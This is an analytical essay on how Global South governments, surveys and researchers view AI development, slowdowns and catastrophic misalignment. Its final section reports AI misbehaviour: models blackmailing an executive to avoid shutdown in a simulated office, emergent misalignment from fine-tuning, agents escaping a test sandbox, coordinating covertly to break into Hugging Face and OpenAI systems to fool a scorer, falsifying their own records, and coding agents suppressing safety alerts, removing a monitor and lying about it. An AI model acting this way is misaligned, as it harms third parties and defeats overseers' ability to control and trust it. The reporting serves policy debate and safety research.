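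Countries can want access to AI without siding with China, whose officials and companies have interests too. China benefits if other countries build on its models. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Powell's *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* notes that Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year for all of them together. In *Why the Global South should rewrite AI’s colonial code*, a column in a Bangladeshi newspaper, Kibria sees echoes of older great-power behaviour in China's plan for a world AI organisation.

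### What African governments say

Iluobe and Selvan offer some evidence about how much African governments worry about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. The texts were too few and too varied to sort by computer, so they read each one in full and rated it against set criteria, including its general tone, its emphasis on development and the prominence of safety.

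They also distinguished two kinds of safety concern. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased software and surveillance. "Structural" risks are longer-term and include the concentration of power in a few companies or states and the possibility that advanced systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Catastrophic misalignment is a structural risk.

All 13 national strategies strongly emphasised development. The six from Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia rated low on safety. Governments that discussed risks mostly discussed proximate ones, and structural risks received little attention anywhere. Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so what their officials wrote can be compared with what their leaders and ministers said.

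| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Four of the nine countries rate lower in speeches than in strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." One possible reason is that strategies follow international models with a standard chapter on risk, while ministers giving speeches talk about what voters and investors want to hear.

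The sample is small, though, and the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement. They place Ethiopia among the countries that focus much more on adoption, even though they rate the safety content of its strategy above South Africa's. They left out some material because of language and translation problems, and included speeches only if they were mainly about AI. Most African states have no AI strategy at all. Public statements also show what governments choose to stress, which may differ from what they do.

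Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the idea that safety is a luxury good that governments buy once they have met basic needs, but they give two replies. First, many AI risks are already present in Africa, and dependence on foreign technology is building up now, so waiting isn't like putting off a luxury. Second, they argue that the choice between safety and opportunity is partly artificial, because large technology firms influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

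Their first reply works well for disinformation and surveillance. It is a weaker reason for a finance minister with unfunded hospitals to spend money on misaligned superintelligence, a more distant risk that her country can't prevent alone. A better reason for her to engage now is that other countries are already writing the rules, and sending a few capable negotiators costs much less than building a laboratory.

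### Hope, worry and who answers surveys

Public surveys seem to support Arora's picture, at least for China. Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents regarded AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In a 2025 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 73% of Chinese respondents and 52% of Americans were willing to trust AI output. *Глас от Пекин*, a Bulgarian account of Au's article for the *Guardian*, mentions another poll in which 93% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their daily lives, the highest share of any country.

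Qian doubts that these answers express simple enthusiasm. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state companies by the end of 1999, and she argues that people learned to treat adaptation as the only permissible response to upheaval. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI and get no help may learn to use it as fast as she can, and her survey answers could look the same as an enthusiast's.

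China is also a poor proxy for countries that have no AI industry. In many of those countries, online surveys miss most of the people who matter to the development argument. The *Welfare for all* article puts internet access in India at 24% of rural households and 66% of urban ones. If two thirds of all households were rural and a survey reached every connected household equally well, rural households would make up only about 42% of the sample. Weighting can correct the proportion, but it can't add the views of villagers who have never been online. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports that only 30% of people in sub-Saharan Africa use the internet, although 81% live within reach of mobile broadband.

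Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle the argument over how fast to develop AI, because these questions are about benefits, trust and everyday use. A farmer can welcome an AI monsoon forecast and still want the next frontier model tested before release.

### What a slowdown would delay

The best reply to the development argument is that most of the tools it relies on already exist. When the World Bank launched its 2026 report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, told developing countries to seize the "lifeline" that AI had thrown them. But Oman Observer's *Embrace AI or be left behind* reports that he also said they "do not need large models or big data centres" to benefit. Hindustan Times' *Making Artificial Intelligence work where it matters most* describes such "small AI", including Nuru, an app that lets Kenyan farmers photograph a diseased leaf and get a diagnosis even where the connection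 is poor. Slowing the most capable models would not affect Nuru. According to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, Narayanan similarly argues that poorer countries will gain from adopting AI but would be foolish to join the race for the biggest model.

If poor countries can prosper with small models, it is hard to argue that slower progress at the frontier would be a disaster for them. It would still do them some harm, because cheap models often improve when developers copy methods from expensive ones, and the *Hindustan Times* article calls small AI an entry point to more advanced systems. A two-year delay at the frontier could eventually delay better tools for a nurse in Malawi, though probably by less than two years if better local data would help her more than a better general model.

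The measures that accompany pacing could hurt her more. Amodei wants to stop the unauthorised "distillation" of frontier models, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If some of the cheap open models that people use in poorer countries depend on distillation, a crackdown could make those models worse or slower to improve. Chip controls could raise the price of computing for countries that nobody considers a threat. Supporters of pacing can defend these measures as protection against theft or military rivals, but they should assess the harms separately, because a year of extra testing before release doesn't require chip controls.

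Another reply is that the promised gains may not arrive, however frontier AI develops. Daily Maverick's *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?* (2026) summarises research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on how technologies spread. New technologies now reach poor countries almost as quickly as rich ones, but fewer people there use them and they change less of the economy. Comin and Mestieri attribute about 80% of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820 to changes in how soon technologies arrived and how deeply they spread.

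The obstacles are fairly ordinary. Vota says that in sub-Saharan Africa mobile data costs 20% of income per person, compared with 1% in North America, and only 22% of primary schools have electricity. Official aid from rich countries fell by 6% in real terms in 2024 and probably by between 9% and 17% in 2025. Latif fears that donors will use AI demonstrations as political cover for such cuts. If a school's main obstacle is electricity, slowing frontier AI development for a year would make little difference to it. But some benefits can get past these obstacles. The monsoon forecasts worked over ordinary text messages, and people waiting for benefits like that would lose something if a slowdown delayed them.

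The remaining reply is that governments don't speak for all their citizens. A BRICS declaration records what 11 governments could agree on, and a government may want AI for surveillance as well as for clinics. Orembo argues that civil society groups should take part in safety institutions because they often see harm in communities before it appears in any official record. Some Southern writers want a pause themselves. But the American and British governments don't speak for all their citizens either, and nobody elected Amodei. Anyone who discounts Ethiopia's enthusiasm for AI on these grounds should therefore discount an American company's caution too.

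### Terms that others could accept

A slowdown would be easier to defend abroad if it guaranteed access to existing tools. A rule could apply only to models above a set capability level and leave weaker ones available, including open models that people have already downloaded. Governments that restricted chips could exempt computing for health, farming and education, and use inspections to prevent it from being diverted to other uses. Guterres's proposed fund would help with the costs that exemptions can't remove. Open models close to the limit would be the difficult cases, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

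Shared evaluation would address the Costa Rican minister's complaint. Amodei's embedded evaluators could include people from countries without frontier companies, or from a regional institute under the African Union. Companies would have fair concerns about leaks, but they already have those about any outsider and could use the same background checks and contracts.

Wider evaluation would also help with verification. As the *New Indian Express* columnist points out, the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, and other governments would be more likely to believe them if they weren't all American.

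The hardest part to win would be a vote on thresholds, meaning the test results or incidents that would start or end a slowdown. Under Amodei's second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate their limits. India and Brazil are democracies, but that wouldn't give them a place in an agreement among companies based elsewhere. Giving every country a vote has problems too. A majority might set the limits too loosely, a rich state might buy support with cheap chips, and the United States or China could ignore the result.

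Pearls and Irritations' *The Global South's AI moment* suggests starting with informal norms, which helped lead to a treaty against landmines despite resistance from great powers. Countries outside the AI race could begin by publishing the thresholds they want companies to meet and the evidence of compliance they would accept. They could then refuse government contracts to companies that wouldn't let their evaluators check.

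## The case from the Global South for taking misalignment seriously

Setting thresholds and checking whether companies meet them would take staff and money that a poor country could use for clinics. Some researchers think it should do so anyway, because it can address both the harms AI causes now and a possible catastrophe. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the conflict between safety and development a "false dichotomy", partly because people are more willing to use AI when they trust it, and their trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions.

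That is a good reason to test a medical chatbot but a weaker one to worry about a loss of control, since people could use a reliable product for years while its developer lost control of a newer one. Cecil Abungu, who coordinates a research programme called ILINA, deals with catastrophe more directly in two papers with different co-authors.

### Six reasons for concern

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) consider systems that could arrive within five to ten years, do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They expect these systems to do the most damage where institutions are weak, wars recur and economies depend on cheap labour.

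Their first reason is economic. If AI can do telemarketing or IT support for less than workers abroad charge, companies in rich countries may bring the work home and automate it. Better robots could later do the same to factory jobs. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but cheap labour isn't their main advantage in trade, and they are better placed to capture the productivity gains.

Autonomous weapons let leaders fight while risking fewer of their own soldiers, which makes wars easier to start. Some experts doubt that armies and militias in poorer countries will have the knowledge or computers to use such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers often supply these forces. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have all faced accusations of sending drones and weapons to the warring sides in Sudan.

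AI could also help repressive governments stay in power. A ruler could set AI agents to follow dissidents indefinitely at little cost. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI weapon that people could control would be less likely to disobey. Many Southern countries have recently experienced dictatorship, and their courts and campaign groups are often too weak to resist.

The fourth reason is manipulation. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They add that less educated people may be easier to manipulate, but their evidence comes from research on misinformation. Education may not protect people much against very persuasive AI, which has already been more persuasive than champion debaters.

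Abungu and colleagues also fear for local cultures, because developers train models mostly on Western text. One study found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to post-training with human ratings. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would change a model's basic outlook.

The last reason Abungu and colleagues give is misalignment. They fear that reward misspecification could lead a highly capable system to seek power and end up killing a great many people or everyone.

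Only this last reason concerns catastrophic misalignment. The dangers from war and dictatorship would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, and a dictator would prefer an obedient system. A reader could therefore accept the first five reasons and reject the sixth, which relies on instrumental convergence, an idea Thorstad and Gallow dispute. Abungu and colleagues explain why people far from the laboratories should care if misalignment is likely, but they don't offer new evidence that it is.

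### A risk that other people impose

Abungu and colleagues say that mass deaths are bad anywhere, but "particularly unjust" when they happen in poorer countries because of technology that richer countries built mainly for their own benefit. They add that extinction would betray the duty to future generations that many Southern communities recognise in their traditions.

Suppose a country builds a dam just upstream of its border. It gets most of the electricity, decides how high to build the wall and employs the engineers. The people downstream, across the border, get little of the electricity, can't inspect the wall and may have no sirens or rescue boats. Even a small chance of collapse gives them a fair claim to inspect the dam. They would be foolish to ignore the danger because foreigners designed it.

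A misaligned system that copied itself across the internet could easily cross borders. In 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own country, so governments there might notice the danger late. A country without spare equipment and specialists would also take longer to restore power or payment systems.

Critics complain that a few countries and companies set the safety agenda. People excluded from setting it can reasonably ignore it if a loss of control is impossible, but if it is possible, a few companies are taking chances with everyone's lives, and those people have a strong reason to demand a say.

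National rules can't replace a say in how AI is developed, because people can often get round a ban on an online system with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore want governments to get involved while companies are still developing these systems. They recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI in particular, national and regional policies that cover its risks, and coalitions to put pressure on the companies and Western governments.

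The unfairness of a risk doesn't make it more likely, however. Differences in the ability to recover matter only if there are survivors, so in the case of extinction the unfairness lies in who took the gamble and who expected to gain from it. If a few countries slowed AI development without consulting anyone else, and this delayed useful medical tools, the delay would also harm many of the same people. Anyone who objects to imposed risk should want poorer countries to have a say both in whether to take the risk and in whether to slow down.

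### Southern calls for restraint in 2026

Mithun MK (2026) made a similar case in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in an Indian newspaper in September 2026. AI agents had by then broken into the systems of real organisations, and the BRICS leaders had just discussed how to adopt AI while the people building it were calling its development reckless. MK wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other states with frontier AI on a temporary pause, with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. Governments would agree in advance which capabilities should trigger more testing or a halt.

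MK would combine the pause with wider access to AI, public computing and systems for local languages, because a pause alone would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He bases his argument on failures that have already happened, and says no government should base its policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast. His proposal is therefore easier to support for people who think extinction is very unlikely, but he doesn't explain why the US or China would accept India's terms.

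When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI could kill everyone. An editorial in the South African newspaper Business Day said this "may sound alarmist" but should spur governments into urgent action. It considered national rules more urgent than global ones, which will take a long time to agree. National rules could deal sooner with harm from AI in local banks and hospitals, but they would do little about a system that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

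President Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit that the group should set up a body to evaluate AI independently, according to iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*. He also called for companies to report serious incidents, for stricter safeguards for more capable systems, and for investment in poorer countries' own AI. He pointed out that outside oversight is normal in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and banking.

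The leading American companies are outside BRICS, so the new body could examine their unreleased models only with their consent or under pressure from its members. South Africa also had no AI policy. iAfrica's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* reports that the government had withdrawn a draft in April over fictitious academic references, which made up at least 10% of the total according to a law firm's analysis. The withdrawal was embarrassing, but South Africa can still be right about outside inspection without a finished policy.

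In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) say the debate has split people into those who fear AI could kill everyone, those who think its builders are trying to fool the public, and those who don't know. They propose a fourth group, who think both fears may be right. On this view, people can distrust Amodei's motives and still take the danger seriously. Samrat X and Sharma note that academic researchers such as Hinton share the worry, though Hinton also said nobody really knows how to estimate the odds sensibly.

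### What the Global South network plans to do

Researchers have also started to organise. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit in February. The founding partners include Digital Futures Lab, whose founder Urvashi Aneja presented the plans, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and ITS Rio. They announced five projects for the first year:

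- tests of how well models work in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to help build a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including ways to study effects on jobs
- tests of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of some local languages in which the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency.

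The network mainly addresses the harms that Orembo described, and none of the five projects is about loss of control. But people who learn to test models independently and record incidents could later use those skills to investigate misaligned agents. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out that several similar networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

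### Influence without a frontier laboratory

A right to be consulted gives a country little influence if nobody has to listen. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Singapore could have more influence over catastrophic AI risk than most experts assume. They look at computing, the workers who rate AI answers, openly available models and international negotiations. The 2024 paper leaves Singapore out of the Global South, which removes one of the best examples.

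Abungu and colleagues argue for regulating computing because developers may one day train dangerous systems in Southern data centres. In 2023 India already had a supercomputer that ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. Host governments could require companies to report large training runs, identify the customers who rent their computers, and accept random inspections. But Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies have tended to train their models near home and that American regulation would probably matter most. They add that many Southern governments are desperate for investment, so a company that disliked one country's inspections might find another country willing to waive them.

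One contractor reportedly paid people in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day to label data for AI training. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages and psychological support for such workers, and higher taxes on the industry, partly because these would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They admit that rich companies might simply pay. A more serious problem is that higher wages could make AI less safe. Developers use human ratings to make models behave better, and if ratings cost more, they might buy fewer or use AI raters instead. The workers deserve better pay in any case, but raising it is a poor way to slow dangerous AI.

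A small team in India or Singapore might turn a safe open model into a dangerous one, because even a large model can be adapted on a single chip. One technique cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from over 780 gigabytes to 48. Abungu and colleagues want such teams to assess the risks, and to get official approval before release if the risks are severe or very uncertain. They concede that most Southern countries lack regulators capable of overseeing this, but think India and Singapore could manage it. These rules could prevent an accident at home, but they wouldn't give either country much influence over OpenAI.

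International negotiations are more promising. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India helped secure an agreement that developed countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. In 2001, during the HIV/AIDS epidemic, African and other developing countries won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that made it easier for governments to let manufacturers copy patented medicines without the owner's consent.

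But in both cases, poorer countries mostly won more freedom for themselves. Getting the United States or China to stop a training run would mean restraining the strongest states. Abungu and colleagues also cite the Non-Aligned Movement's influence on reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Southern governments could also vote to weaken safety rules if they decide that highly capable AI is essential to development. The emphasis on access in the BRICS declaration suggests that some already lean towards this view.

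Government purchasing and mineral exports give countries less control over dangerous research. Aneja sees purchasing as an important way to shape the market, and governments could use it to make companies test their products in more languages. But buyers can refuse only what a company offers to sell, and the break-ins of 2026 began during companies' own tests. A country that exports metals for electronics could threaten to withhold them, but withholding them would also hurt its own miners and the makers of phones and cars. Abungu and colleagues (2023) do not include minerals among the means of influence they discuss.

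### Scarce researchers and Northern funders

A specialist who spends a year studying whether frontier models deceive their testers can't spend that year testing a medical translation tool. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that Southern governments have too few AI experts and too little money, but they treat these shortages as a reason to act early, since Southern regulators may otherwise respond too late. They don't estimate what their proposed expert groups would cost. In the 2023 paper, they describe catastrophic AI as one of several important concerns, without claiming it is obviously the most important.

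Wiaterek and Perlo suggest a sensible division of labour. Researchers in poorer countries would concentrate on local problems instead of repeating safety work done elsewhere, while regional bodies would pool these countries' scientists and represent the countries on possible catastrophes. If ten countries each had five people who could evaluate an advanced model, and each lent one to a regional team, the team would have ten members and 40 people would remain for local work. Ten people would be too few to check every frontier model, but enough to question a company's test results and take part in inspections.

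The published evidence doesn't establish that Northern safety organisations are paying Southern researchers to repeat their views, as some critics may suspect. The think tank that published the 2024 paper lists the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie, as supporters. Several of the paper's authors have ties to safety or existential-risk groups at Cambridge, Oxford and Harvard, but these don't show who paid for the work. The 2023 paper names no funder, although it describes Open Philanthropy as by far the leading grant maker in the field. It also takes its account of dangerous systems from Carlsmith, who worked there, and assumes that his argument is plausible.

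Funders could influence this research without asking for a particular conclusion. If most jobs and grants for this work come from institutions that already fear catastrophe, researchers who share that fear are more likely to get them. Their arguments may still be right, but several papers from the same small field are weaker evidence than several independent judgements.

The commentators of September 2026 aren't fully independent either, since MK, Business Day and Ramaphosa were all responding to warnings from people who worked at AI companies. Contact with those companies can also make people less afraid. allAfrica's *AI Can Help Tackle South Africa's Service Delivery Challenges* (2026) reports that in November, after five days in Silicon Valley, Ramaphosa said he had once feared AI would "remove human agency". Now that he had met its developers, he stressed that people could intervene to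 stop it from "running amok". The day after that report appeared, he again called for independent evaluation.

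## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

The calls for restraint from India and South Africa in 2026 were responses to reports that AI agents had misbehaved. Hardly anyone disputes the reports. The dispute is over why the agents acted as they did, and whether the same cause could lead a much more capable system to take control from people. There are three main explanations:

- Early power-seeking: the agents have begun to pursue access, resources or freedom from oversight, and later systems will do the same on a larger scale.
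- Test-cheating: training rewarded the agents for high scores, so they cheat to get them, but they have no wider aims.
- Poor security: developers put capable software behind weak barriers with little supervision, and ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble.

More than one of these explanations could be true, but they point to different remedies. Better barriers would deal with poor security, and developers could reduce cheating by changing what training rewards. Early power-seeking would be a reason to stop building more capable agents until someone knows how to prevent it.

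### Blackmail in a simulated office

Laboratory experiments came before the incidents. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the best-known version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the goal conflict, blackmail almost disappeared.

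This looks like early power-seeking, since the models acted to avoid being shut down. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why it may not be. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

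Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers describe the results as though models had beliefs and desires. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. That may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, though an odd move may simply be a bad one. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

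Critics point out that Anthropic's scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledged. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. The critics compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour at home can't be inferred from his performance as a gangster.

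Anthropic's control condition partly addresses this objection, because it shows that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This at best suggests that the models were not just playing along with a story, since, as Summerfield and colleagues warn, written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what produces a model's behaviour. The comparison with an actor also fails once an agent has real tools, because an actor playing a gangster hurts nobody, but an agent playing a blackmailer with a real email account would send the email.

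Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also answer the objection that any sign of scheming should count because the stakes are so high, arguing that high stakes can justify precautions but don't make weak evidence stronger.

### Narrow lessons that spread

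In 2025, Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour in models without an elaborate story. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on a small set of 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

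The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on a preregistered set of 48. Someone who saw only the striking examples would overestimate the effect. Still, Summerfield and colleagues praise this work for carefully testing when the behaviour generalises.

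According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the change didn't appear in controls where the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code that the request presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. One explanation is that a model learns what sort of author would write such answers, and then writes like that author on every subject. A programmer who adds flaws to a customer's software without warning is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no reason to think that of a teacher who writes the same code for a security class.

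*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the result to bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In four openly available models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm that the harmful training had strengthened. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal.

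That is encouraging, because a fault is less frightening if researchers can find and reverse it. Vetter and colleagues also found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the problem, although training on questions and answers made from the same material did. Having too many stories about evil machines in the training data is therefore not a full explanation.

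However, asking a model whether it is misaligned is not a reliable test. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting versions that behaved badly described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned.

These results make the test-cheating explanation less comforting, because if developers accidentally reward an agent for cheating, it may learn other harmful behaviour too. But they do not show a system with a lasting plan to gain power. The researchers chose the harmful training, and a model that gives a vicious answer to one question may give a harmless answer to the next.

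### Training misbehaviour away

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to remove covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They taught models rules against it and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model, o4-mini.

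The thirtyfold fall is substantial, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be taking a test. The researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, which rose when the models were less aware. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside tests. The same problem appears in Carlsmith's example of simulated organisms that copied themselves more slowly in the test environment.

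Later models have also done better on the office scenario. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, described very little of the behaviour found in the earlier study. But it also noted that the model often said it seemed to be in a test, so the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about interpreting safety tests applies here too.

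Summerfield and colleagues urge caution about the phrase "evaluation awareness". In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked which came from tests. The models did better than chance, but this doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself. The work by OpenAI and Apollo is stronger evidence because it linked models' remarks about testing to changes in their behaviour.

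Alignment training clearly changes behaviour, and the rates of misaligned behaviour that developers can measure have fallen substantially. The most important rates are those in situations a model doesn't recognise as a test, and the incidents of 2026 provided some evidence about them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both described the incident on 26 August. For the independent investigation, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood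 Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They took no payment for the assessment.

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another through a system not meant for communication. Early in July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within six hours, 76 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

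The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. After 13 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July.

The agents appear to have wanted a better test score. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw, but Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and inferred that a scorer would check how they had got the answers. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could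 fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
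| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account also thought the agent's goal was limited. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mostly finding out what it could do.

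The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack anyway. Some refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did.

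At least 20% of the agents in the study showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% altered small parts of them. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automatic scorer. They showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. Other agents persuaded one to end its run for this purpose while it still had a large budget left.

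Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records, which were far too long for three people to read. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that its accounts were often biased towards the agent it was describing. They can't rule out that it misled them.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 computers.

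A capable model that is told to hack and has access to the real internet by mistake may attack real targets without any aim beyond its task. Poor security therefore explains these cases more easily than it explains the Hugging Face attack, although a well-aligned agent would ideally notice that its target was real and stop.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped, which suggests that the problem persisted in a newer model despite the extra alignment work OpenAI had started after July. But OpenAI caught the problem before release, as its safety process is supposed to do.

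In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misalignment under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and included six cases from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, summarises these as models hiding mistakes and making up data. This behaviour is closer to covering up poor work than to seeking power.

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October are harder to interpret because neither agent was taking a test. Both were doing routine engineering work inside the company, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A researcher asked one agent to collect feedback from staff messages without posting any itself. The agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, then decided that it did and had them suppressed. It told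 the researcher only that it had sent no messages. The other agent removed the safety monitor while copying software from one place to another, then denied it when the user asked.

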